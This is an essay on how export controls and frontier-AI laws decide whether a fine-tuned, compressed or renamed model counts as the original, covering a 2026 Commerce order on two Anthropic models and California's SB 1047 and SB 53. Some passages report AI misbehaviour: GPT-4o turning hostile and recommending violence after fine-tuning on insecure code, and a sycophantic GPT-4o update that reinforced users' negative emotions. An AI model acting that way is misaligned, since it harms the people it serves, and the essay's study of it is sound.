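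Rozenshtein raised another argument, that an answer from the model could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, equipment for cyberattacks. That would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual outputs. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis. The objection about remote access seems stronger in light of BIS's opinions, since the department would have had to explain why it had changed its position.

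No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, or on which models the order covered. Anthropic negotiated and did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion is a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

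### The names in the letters

Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June four days after Lutnick sent it. News outlets and law firms have quoted the main passages of the later two. Lutnick used more than one form of the names:

| Letter | Words for the models | Effect on Mythos 5 | Effect on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model"; "the Mythos or Fable models" | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
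| 26 June | "the Covered Models"; "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | "Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5"; "the Mythos or Fable models" | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The version without numbers matters most because it appears in the sentence that imposed the requirement. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reproduces that sentence from Bloomberg. On its own, "the Mythos or Fable models" could mean two whole families, including earlier and later members, but given the numbered names, it is probably shorthand for the two products on sale that week.

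The withdrawal supports the narrower reading. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as relying on an evaluation of the risks "now presented by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5" before he lifted restrictions on "the Mythos or Fable models". If the second phrase covered whole model families, he was lifting restrictions on models that BIS had not evaluated.

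"Covered Models" is capitalised like a defined term, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and other reports quote it without a definition. It presumably meant the same two products. None of the passages that these outlets and law firms quote from the three letters mentions versions, successors or derivatives of the named models. The closest is Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases, which didn't put those releases under a licence.

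It wasn't clear how many models the government had controlled. On 18 June four members of Congress, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, wrote to Lutnick. The heading of their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), names both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but ends with the singular "Model". They described the order as concerning "a single AI model", and a paragraph later wrote of "the affected models". By Anthropic's description, the two products share one set of weights, so the number of models depends on whether one counts products or sets of weights.

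The members asked Lutnick twelve questions, none about versions or derivatives. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The capability may have been the reason for choosing these two models, but the order applied to them by name, so a competitor's model that was just as good at hacking could remain unrestricted.

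### Cases the wording left open

Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic had released in April, is the hardest of the real cases. Anthropic presented Mythos 5 as an upgrade to it. Read literally, the phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" includes Mythos Preview, but the numbered names exclude it.

Accounts of what happened to the Preview conflict. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced on 12 June that access to all the company's other models would continue, which implies that the Preview stayed available. But thezvi quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, as describing the halt as the end of an early period of experiments with Mythos, which she called "a limited preview". She may have meant the April model, or she may have applied its description to Mythos 5, which went to the same partners.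 Anthropic's statement is the more direct evidence, but it shows how the company read the order, not how Lutnick would have read it.

Internal fine-tunes would have been a pressing problem if the controls had lasted. Suppose a team at Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 a little further for its own research and wanted a Canadian colleague to use the result. The quoted wording doesn't settle whether that needed a licence. If the team had trained an adapter, she would still have been using the original weights, so it would be hard to argue that she didn't have the model. An ordinary fine-tune would have been a less clear case. But the risk that Lutnick cited would have been much the same in both cases, and he had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so a careful company would probably have assumed that it needed a licence, even without a clear answer in the text.

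A renamed copy looks easier to classify. If Anthropic had put the same weights and safeguards back on sale on 13 June as "Claude Saga", few people would have accepted that the order didn't cover it. Lutnick could also have sent another letter naming it the same day, and a government that can act that quickly has less need to define what counts as the original model.

Nothing in the quoted passages extends the order to a student model trained on Fable 5's answers. The letter was also addressed to Anthropic. "You must submit an application", Lutnick wrote, and a foreign laboratory that had collected answers between 9 and 12 June was not the "you". (Customers were less sure of their own position. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that a deemed export could occur if a company's foreign staff used the models indirectly, or if its software automatically sent their requests to them.)

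If Anthropic's classifiers flagged any of the laboratory's requests as attempted distillation, Opus 4.8 would have answered them instead of Fable 5. The student would then descend partly from a model that the government had never controlled, even though the laboratory had sent every request to Fable 5. Anthropic notified users of each switch, so the laboratory could have separated the two models' answers, but nobody could tell from the finished student alone whether the laboratory had done so.

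Anthropic never had to decide whether the order applied to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of the two models, because they came out after it was withdrawn. Had the order still been in force, the numbered names would have been a reason to think it didn't cover them, though the family names would have been a reason to think it did. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, but that doesn't settle the question. Because he withdrew the 12 June requirement, he or a successor would have to make a new decision to control Mythos 5.2, and could name it then.

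### Weights or service?

Much of the controls' wording fits a file of weights. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts that needed a licence, such as taking the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and releasing it to a foreigner on American soil. But Anthropic served both models from its own computers and didn't send the weights to customers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees, not its customers. Lutnick told Amodei that the purpose was to take the model away from customers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays at home.

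The partial release is also hard to explain if the names referred to weights. From 26 June, Anthropic could give its Canadian engineer Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one to give her Fable 5, which was the same model with more safeguards. A listed power company could receive Mythos 5 for all its staff. If Anthropic had switched on Fable's classifiers for that company, it would effectively have been supplying Fable 5, so adding safeguards would have brought back the licence requirement.

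The distinction makes more sense if the names stood for two services with different customers. Mythos 5 went to organisations that the government had approved one by one, and Fable 5 to anyone with an account. The weights reading can be defended, because export controls often allow an item to go to one buyer and not another. On that reading, there was one controlled item, and Lutnick freed it for trusted recipients first, but then he had no reason to keep Fable 5 from them. Perhaps nobody thought about it, since an organisation with Mythos 5 would seldom want the restricted version.

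The way the controls ended suggests even more strongly that officials had the service in mind. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the weights of Fable 5 were the same on 30 June as on 12 June, and only a classifier had changed. Anyone running their own copy of the weights could leave that classifier off. Yet the withdrawal applied to any export of either model. Read literally, it removed the licence requirement for sending the weights abroad because Anthropic had improved the classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording fits a product with its safeguards in place much better than it fits a file of weights.

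The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Lutnick also lifted the controls on Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. For that model, he could rely only on Anthropic's promises and its control over who could log in. After 30 June, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations and coordinated with the government on adding more, although it no longer needed a licence to widen access.

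## When is a changed model still the same model?

Deciding whether Mythos 5.2 is still Mythos 5 requires what philosophers call an identity condition, a way to tell whether something before a change and something after it are the same thing. At least five are plausible for AI models. But a change can only produce a different model if it affects something that belongs to the model, so it helps to settle first what belongs to it.

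### What belongs to the model

Sun and colleagues define a model as trained weights plus architecture. For each part of a typical chatbot, they asked whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of numbers set by training. The weights meet both tests, and so does a LoRA adapter, so attaching one to Alder changes the model. The system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation) doesn't qualify, and neither does a database that the chatbot looks things up in.

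They are less definite about filters. They count a trained filter as part of the model in some cases, but elsewhere treat filters as components of the surrounding system. Under another of their principles, trained parts form one model if they work together on a single output and nobody can use them separately for that purpose. Fable 5's classifiers judge conversations separately from the main model, which suggests that the classifiers are not part of it and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model.

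The distinction came up in a criminal case in September 2025, when a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the ability to write explicit content came with the model. The court blamed the developers' own choices, including their changes to the system prompts. By Sun and colleagues' definition, the developers had changed how the chatbot behaved without changing the model.

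Sun and colleagues say their definition doesn't settle how large a modification must be to create a new model. They also leave open whether replacing a model's activation functions, the simple formulas that transform numbers between layers, creates a new model when every weight stays the same. A recital in the EU AI Act says developers can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but it doesn't specify the point at which that happens.

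### Five tests

Under the strictest test, **identical weights**, two models are the same only if every number in one file matches the corresponding number in the other. Like a comparison of hashes, this test works for a renamed copy of Alder but fails for the compressed Alder-Q. It also fails for a model with new activation functions, which counts as the same because all the weights match but may behave quite differently.

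A second test is **descent from the same training run**. A model passes if its weights came from Alder's training run or were made by altering weights that did. Alder-Q and Alder-F both pass, whatever their makers call them. However, the test also groups together models that perform very differently. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect made-up answers, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the training examples. Most of the detectors scored about 0.97 for accuracy, but about one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. All 59 count as the same model under this test because they descend from one training run.

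**Closeness of weights** requires a measure of distance. One can subtract each weight from its counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Two models count as the same if the distance is below some limit. Alder-Q should pass, as should most light fine-tunes. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model expressed anti-human views and recommended violence in answer to questions unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin's explanation is that the model could already play an "evil" character, and the training merely pushed it towards that character. A simple adapter can do this by adding the same set of numbers to the model's internal calculations every time it runs.

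Comparing two model files position by position can also wrongly suggest that they contain different models. If someone reorders the units within a layer and rearranges their connections to match, the two files will look very different, but the model will produce the same outputs.

The **similar behaviour** test avoids that error because it ignores the weights and compares what the models do. But it would wrongly treat a competitor's model, trained from scratch, as Alder if the two happened to get the same results. The answer also depends on how the models are compared. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, considers two methods. One compares the models' levels of ability in four broad areas, and the other compares their answers question by question.

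Comparing models by ability can give a different result from comparing them by their answers. Two models that each solve 70% of the hard problems have similar ability, but they may fail on different problems. Conversely, a modified model may give the same answers as the original up to a certain difficulty and do far better beyond it, so that its measured ability rises sharply even though few answers change.

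Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing broad abilities for general-purpose models, but this could miss a narrow change that matters a great deal. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Such a model could still be as good at logic and reading as before.

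Under the last test, **continuity of developer and product name**, a new version is the same model if the same company offers it under the same name. The law already treats companies similarly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a corporation persists even if every part of it is replaced. The test suits a regulator who wants one company to answer for a product through all its updates. It works badly when a model's behaviour changes but its name doesn't. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and later wrote that the new version had tried to please users in ways that included reinforcing negative emotions. The test also lets anyone make a downloaded copy of Alder count as a different model by renaming it.

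Applied to the Alder family, the tests give these results:

| Test | Exact copy that another company renamed | Alder-Q (compressed) | Alder-F (light fine-tune) | Alder-C (long further training) | Dune (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Same | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Descent from the same run | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Close weights | Same | Probably the same | Probably the same | Depends on the limit | No comparison possible |
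| Similar behaviour | Same | Probably the same | Depends on the training data | Probably different | Could be the same |
| Developer and name | Different | Different | Different | Different | Different |

A rule could combine tests, for example by requiring both descent and similar behaviour, which would exclude the competitor's model. But any test that tolerates some change becomes hard to apply when people repeat the change, make several models from one, or combine several models into one.

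### Small changes that add up

Suppose a rule counts a fine-tune as the same model unless the fine-tuning takes at least 3×10^25 FLOP. A company fine-tunes Alder ten times in a row, each time starting from the previous version and using 2×10^25 FLOP. Each step is below the limit, so each version counts as the same model as the one before. Together the steps take 2×10^26 FLOP, as much as Alder's original training. A single fine-tune using that much compute would have counted as a new model.

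Similarity can't settle whether two models are the same, because identity is transitive and similarity isn't. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But suppose two numbers count as similar when they differ by no more than 3. Then 0 is similar to 2, and 2 is similar to 4, but 0 isn't similar to 4.

Thomas Reid used this point in 1785 against John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. Reid imagined a boy who was flogged. As a young officer, he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) is open to the same objection because it defines an AI agent's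 identity by the properties that remain "sufficiently similar" for people to call it the same entity.

A regulator can stop the evasion by always measuring compute from the original model. The second fine-tune then brings the total to 4×10^25 FLOP and crosses the limit. This is sensible, but it no longer tests whether two models are the same. The first fine-tune differs from Alder by as much compute as the second differs from the first, yet the limit separates only the second from the first. The approach also requires good records, because whoever makes the second fine-tune has to know how much compute went into the first.

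A changed model's distance from the original also depends on how the regulator combines differences in scores. Suppose four successive fine-tunes each raise Alder's score by one point, each in a different one of the four areas of ability. If the regulator adds up the differences, the final model is four points from Alder. If the regulator uses only the largest difference, the final model is one point away, the same as after the first fine-tune. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend adding up the differences for this reason. The sum can also shrink if a later fine-tune reverses an earlier one, whereas the total compute spent on a model only grows.

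If behaviour changed suddenly at some point, a regulator could put the limit there, but people may know little about when or how it changes. The sample report on urgent care, for example, didn't test the checkpoints from partway through the fine-tuning, so it couldn't show when the change began or whether it was abrupt. Some models don't have separate steps to count, and Afdideh and colleagues note that the line between periodic retraining and continual learning is blurred. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

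### One original, several successors

According to an ancient story, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing each plank as it rotted, and philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes complicated the puzzle by imagining that someone had kept the old planks and reassembled them, so that two ships had a claim to be the original.

In Hobbes's version of the ship of Theseus, someone keeps the old planks and rebuilds the original ship from them. AI models normally resemble this version. When a developer updates Alder, the new version keeps the name and the customers, but the original weights remain on every disk they were copied to.

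Derek Parfit described a similar case involving a person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon divides Parfit's brain and transplants each half into a different body, and both people wake up with Parfit's memories and character. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Yet it seems wrong to say that he has died, because he would have survived if the surgeon had transplanted only one half. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity, and that one person can be continuous with two later people.

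Fine-tuning regularly turns one model into several that behave differently. Researchers trained some versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and others, as controls, on secure code. Beckmann and Butlin report that the controls showed none of the hostility seen in the versions trained on insecure code. If each version were the same model as GPT-4o, they would also be the same model as each other, and one model would be both hostile and harmless in answer to the same question.

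The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to preserve identity in such cases. He proposed in 1981 that a later thing is the original if it continues the original closely enough and more closely than any rival does. Under this test, Alder-F could not be Alder while an exact copy of Alder existed. If people deleted every copy, Alder-F might become Alder with no change to its own weights.

David Lewis argued that when a person seems to divide, there were two people all along, who shared a body until then. By analogy, "Alder" would have named many models on launch day, one for each line of fine-tunes that people would later make. Lewis's view is consistent, but a regulator who adopted it couldn't know how many models an order covered until years afterwards.

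Merges cause the same difficulty in reverse. Alder-M is the average of Alder-F and Alder-C, so if it were identical to both parents, they would be identical to each other. Treating models as the same when the distance between their weights is below a limit leads to the same contradiction. Every weight in an even average lies halfway between the parents' weights, so Alder-M is half as far from each parent as they are from each other. If Alder-F and Alder-C are 10 units apart and the limit is 6, Alder-M counts as the same model as each parent, even though the parents count as different models.

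### Models, conversations and characters

Recent philosophical work on language models mostly concerns which entity, if any, has a mind. Several philosophers argue that the model is not that entity. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to a "thread", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model partly because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and partly because it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a thread to the shopping cart on a website, which is real and lasting although no single machine holds it.

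Jonathan Birch disagrees. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that these links are not enough to make a lasting individual. He calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks what happens inside the model. As it writes, the model stores intermediate results for each word and uses them to produce later words. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude was completing a rhyming couplet and internally represented the final word, "rabbit", before it began the line. If the service switched to another model halfway through the line, the new model would reread the text but wouldn't have the plan, and might well choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a switch probably replaces one mind with another, whereas Chalmers thinks the same thread continues.

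When Claude Opus 4.8 took over a flagged request from Fable 5, the user was still talking to the same conversational partner according to Chalmers's view, but probably to a new one according to Beckmann and Butlin's. Neither view would have helped the Commerce Department much, because a government worried about who obtains the weights needs to track the weights, whether or not the user's conversational partner has changed.

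For other purposes the model may be the wrong unit. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, which only works if the penalty falls on something with stable goals. That could be a group of copies working together, or a set of weights plus its stored memories. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that an individual is a model in a particular character. In that case, the training on insecure code may have brought out a different individual in GPT-4o while changing the weights only slightly. *The Artificial Self* argues that the conversation, the model and the character are all coherent places to draw the boundary. That seems right, so rule writers have to choose the boundary that suits the rule's purpose.

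### Descent with a cut-off

A rule can cover Alder and its descendants without settling whether Alder-F is Alder. A descendant is any model made by starting from Alder's weights or those of another descendant. Like identity, descent carries over from step to step, so the tenth fine-tune in the series descends from Alder however small the steps were. But one model can have many descendants and several parents. Alder-F and Alder-C both descend from Alder without being identical to each other, and Alder-M descends from all three. Parfit similarly replaced identity with a relation that can hold between one thing and many.

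If a rule covers only Alder and its descendants, the developer could still release a checkpoint saved the day before Alder. That checkpoint would be almost as capable, but it would be an ancestor of Alder. A rule that covers every model descended from the training run that produced Alder closes this gap.

The larger problem is that a model's descendants still count as descendants however much they change. Suppose a regulator covers Alder-F because its maker trained it to do something dangerous. Someone averages Alder-F with a harmless fine-tune of Alder, then averages the result with another harmless fine-tune, and so on for ten rounds. The final model contains 1/1,024 of the changes that distinguished Alder-F from Alder. It has probably lost the dangerous ability, but a rule based on descent alone would still cover it. The rule would also cover a version of Alder-F that someone had deliberately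 retrained to be safe. Over many generations, it would cover more and more models, with weaker and weaker justification.

So the rule also needs a cut-off, such as a limit on added compute or on change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. Any exact figure will be partly arbitrary, as a voting age of 18 is, but some figures are easier to defend than others. Nobody could show that 3×10^25 FLOP is a better limit than 3.1×10^25, but a limit so low that every hobbyist's adapter became a new model would be a mistake.

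What happens to a model beyond the cut-off matters just as much. At the prices used for Alder earlier, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million. If the rule stopped applying after that much further training, a company could spend that amount and own an unregulated model that still had the ability the regulator was worried about. A rule could prevent this by treating the result as a new covered model and making the company responsible for it.

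## How have US threshold rules treated fine-tuned versions?

Under Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, a company that fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The California law now in force counts compute differently and has no category for derivatives. New York and Illinois have passed close copies of it, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

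### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Alder, at 2×10^26 FLOP and $278 million, would have been one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed in late August, defines a "covered model derivative" as any of four things:

- "An unmodified copy of a covered model".
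- A copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools.
- A copy fine-tuned "using a quantity of computing power not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.
- A copy "combined with other software".

Fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10^25 operations or more, also at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model instead.

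Earlier drafts had no such limit. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024 shows the old wording next to its replacement. Under the old wording, any copy of a model, modified or not, was a derivative, and so was any combination of a model with other software. The only exception was for "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model". If a company had downloaded a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and trained it with another 10^27, the result would still have been a derivative. The bill's duties would have stayed with the original developer, although the company had done ten elevenths of the training.

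The June draft made a further exception for models fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original's compute. For Alder, the limit would have been 0.25 × 2×10^26 = 5×10^25 FLOP. Alder-C's maker used 8×10^25 FLOP, or 40% of Alder's compute, so Alder-C would not have been a derivative, while Alder-F, at 0.01%, would have been one.

Applying the percentage meant knowing how much compute the original had taken, so the draft also required developers to give modifiers enough information to work it out. But a model was covered only if it took more than 10^26 operations, and the draft's definition didn't specify whether Alder-C's maker should count the compute used for Alder. If not, Alder-C took only 8×10^25 operations, so it wasn't covered and nobody had duties for it.

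The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes amendments that closed the gap. They replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations and made any fine-tune at or above it a covered model in its own right. The two tests agree when the original took 1.2×10^26 FLOP, since 25% of that is 3×10^25. For an original trained with 10^27 FLOP, however, 25% is 2.5×10^26, while the fixed limit is only 3%. As models grew, the fixed limit would have moved responsibility to modifiers who had done a smaller and smaller share of the work, unless the state raised it. (The bill let a state agency reset the figure from 2027.)

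Legislators added the $10 million cost threshold over the summer. The Future of Life Institute's August explainer, *SB 1047* (2024), describes fine-tunes that exceed both thresholds as new models.

| Version of the bill | Limit for a derivative | Alder-F (2×10^22 FLOP, $28,000) | Alder-C (8×10^25 FLOP, $111 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | None | Derivative | Derivative |
| 5 June | 25% of the original's compute, or 5×10^25 FLOP for Alder | Derivative | Not a derivative, but possibly not a covered model either |
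| Amendments in the 18 June analysis | 3×10^25 FLOP | Derivative | New covered model |
| As passed in August | 3×10^25 FLOP, with a cost above $10 million on both sides of the limit | Neither, if one reads the fine-tuning clause literally | New covered model |

The result for Alder-F in the last row looks like a drafting mistake. Legislators attached the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative as well as to the definition of a new covered model. At the prices used for Alder, $10 million buys 7.2×10^24 FLOP, and 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million. Read literally, the fine-tuning clause therefore covers only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and about $42 million, and nearly all real fine-tunes cost far less. It would be strange to cover an exact copy of Alder and a copy with new tools, but not a copy cheaply trained to help with cyberattacks. A prosecutor could still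 have argued that Alder-F became a derivative once someone combined it with other software, which anyone who builds a product from it has to do.

The bill also doesn't settle what happens when a company splits a large fine-tune of Alder into ten steps of 2×10^25 FLOP. Each step costs about $28 million and is below the compute limit. But the tenth version is also a copy of Alder with 2×10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning in total, so a court could have added the steps together.

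### Who was responsible, and who objected

The bill's main duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one past the limit. A developer had to write a safety protocol before training started, and take reasonable care not to produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risks of later modifications. A stranger who made a small fine-tune of Alder would have had none of these duties, but Alder's developer would have had to consider beforehand what such a fine-tune might do. The maker of Alder-C would have needed its own protocol.

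This was a particular problem for companies that publish weights. They could hardly have relied on refusal training to keep derivatives safe, since removing a model's safety training may cost less than $200. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in Fortune in August 2024 that developers can't predict every use of their models. Critics also feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would make open models impossible to release, since developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

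Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, addressed some of these objections by amending it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator thezvi called the old definition the bill's biggest problem, because it could have made anyone who released open weights liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. He welcomed the 25% limit and summarised the reasoning that, below it, the original developer did most of the work and is still responsible for the consequences.

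He rejected the stronger demand that any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility. Under that rule, a developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo, release the weights, and bear no responsibility for what followed, which would in effect leave open models without rules.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, so open models that people had downloaded would not contain a kill switch. thezvi agreed that the amended text had settled the matter, but he thought it did so by exempting open models from a protection they needed as much as other models did.

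The amendments addressed the complaint about heavily modified models much better than the one about light fine-tunes. An open-weight developer would no longer have been responsible for Alder-C. It would still have had to consider cheap fine-tunes that undo safeguards, at least if the literal reading of the $10 million clause was a mistake. Those fine-tunes are more common and probably more worrying.

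### The federal export rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a category for model weights, 4E091, to the export rules. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, so the bureau never enforced it.

Alder would have been outside the category because its developer published the weights. If the makers of Alder-F and Alder-C kept their weights private, their position depended on which operations counted:

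- Counting all the training behind each model gives 2.0002×10^26 for Alder-F and 2.8×10^26 for Alder-C, so both exceed the threshold. A law firm would have needed a licence to send its lightly tuned Alder-F to an office in Brazil, even though anyone in Brazil could download Alder.
- Counting only the new training gives 2×10^22 and 8×10^25, so neither does.
- A percentage test separates the two. Alder-C's new training is 40% of the compute used for Alder, or 29% of the total behind Alder-C. For Alder-F, both figures are about 0.01%.

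An export control has more reason than a safety law to ignore the compute used to train published weights. A foreign buyer can already download those weights, so a licence requirement can block access only to what the modifier added.

### How California's SB 53 counts compute

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

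In the simplest case, a company modifies its own model. If it trains a base model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that under New York's version of the clause, later training can push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

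The law is less clear when another company does the fine-tuning. Alder-F's training used 2.0002×10^26 FLOP in total, nearly all of it from Alder's training, so it appears to be a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who, for that model, "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The maker of Alder-F used only 2×10^22 FLOP.

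A lawyer could still argue that anyone who fine-tuned Alder is a frontier developer, because the definition of that term refers to the specifications for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. On this broad reading, a hobbyist who fine-tuned Alder would have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

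The consequences would be greater for large companies outside the AI industry. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the revenue can come from any business. A large supermarket chain that spent $28,000 fine-tuning Alder to answer customers' questions would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The narrow reading, which counts only what the person used, is more convincing because it gives the words "the person has used" their ordinary meaning and fits the legislature's finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But it also exempts Alder-C's maker, which used 8×10^25 FLOP, less than the 10^26 threshold. Under SB 1047, that company would have made a new covered model. Under SB 53, it can spend $111 million improving a frontier model and have no duties as a frontier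 developer. It would have those duties only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, which would cost about $139 million at the same prices.

Several companies can also build a frontier model without any of them becoming a frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes Elm, trained with 7×10^25 FLOP, and three others improve it in turn with 2×10^25 each. The training compute for the last version, Elm-3, adds up to 1.3×10^26 FLOP.

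| Model | Original run | Its maker's own training | All training | Is it a frontier model? | Is its maker a frontier developer, on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-F | 2×10^26 | 2×10^22 | 2.0002×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Alder-C | 2×10^26 | 8×10^25 | 2.8×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Elm-3 | 7×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | Depends on how one counts | No |

It is unclear whether Elm-3 meets the threshold, because the law counts the compute from the original run and from the modifications that "the developer" applies. If "the developer" means only the last company, the total is 7×10^25 + 2×10^25 = 9×10^25, just below the threshold, and the compute used by the two companies in between is not counted.

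Published summaries tend to leave this out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, covering initial training and later fine-tuning. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also includes "any subsequent modifications" in New York's identical count, but omits the words about the developer. Elm-3 is a frontier model under either summary, though neither directly addresses a third party's duties.

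Cooley goes a little further and advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether this brings them within New York's law. The advice is sensible and compatible with either reading, but a firm like Alder-F's maker would not need it if the narrow reading were beyond dispute.

Someone who modifies a model may not be able to calculate its total compute. SB 1047's June draft would have required the original developer to help with the calculation, but SB 53's definitions and publication duties contain nothing similar, and a transparency report need not state how much compute a model took. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

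### "Substantially modified"

SB 53 applies a different test when a company that is already a frontier developer changes its own model. The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define that phrase, but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

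If Alder's developer had made Alder-C itself, 8×10^25 FLOP of further training would be hard to call insubstantial. Alder-F is less clear, because even a fine-tune that small can remove a model's refusals. A developer that judged changes only by compute under its framework could release Alder-F without a new report, while one that used test results might have to publish one.

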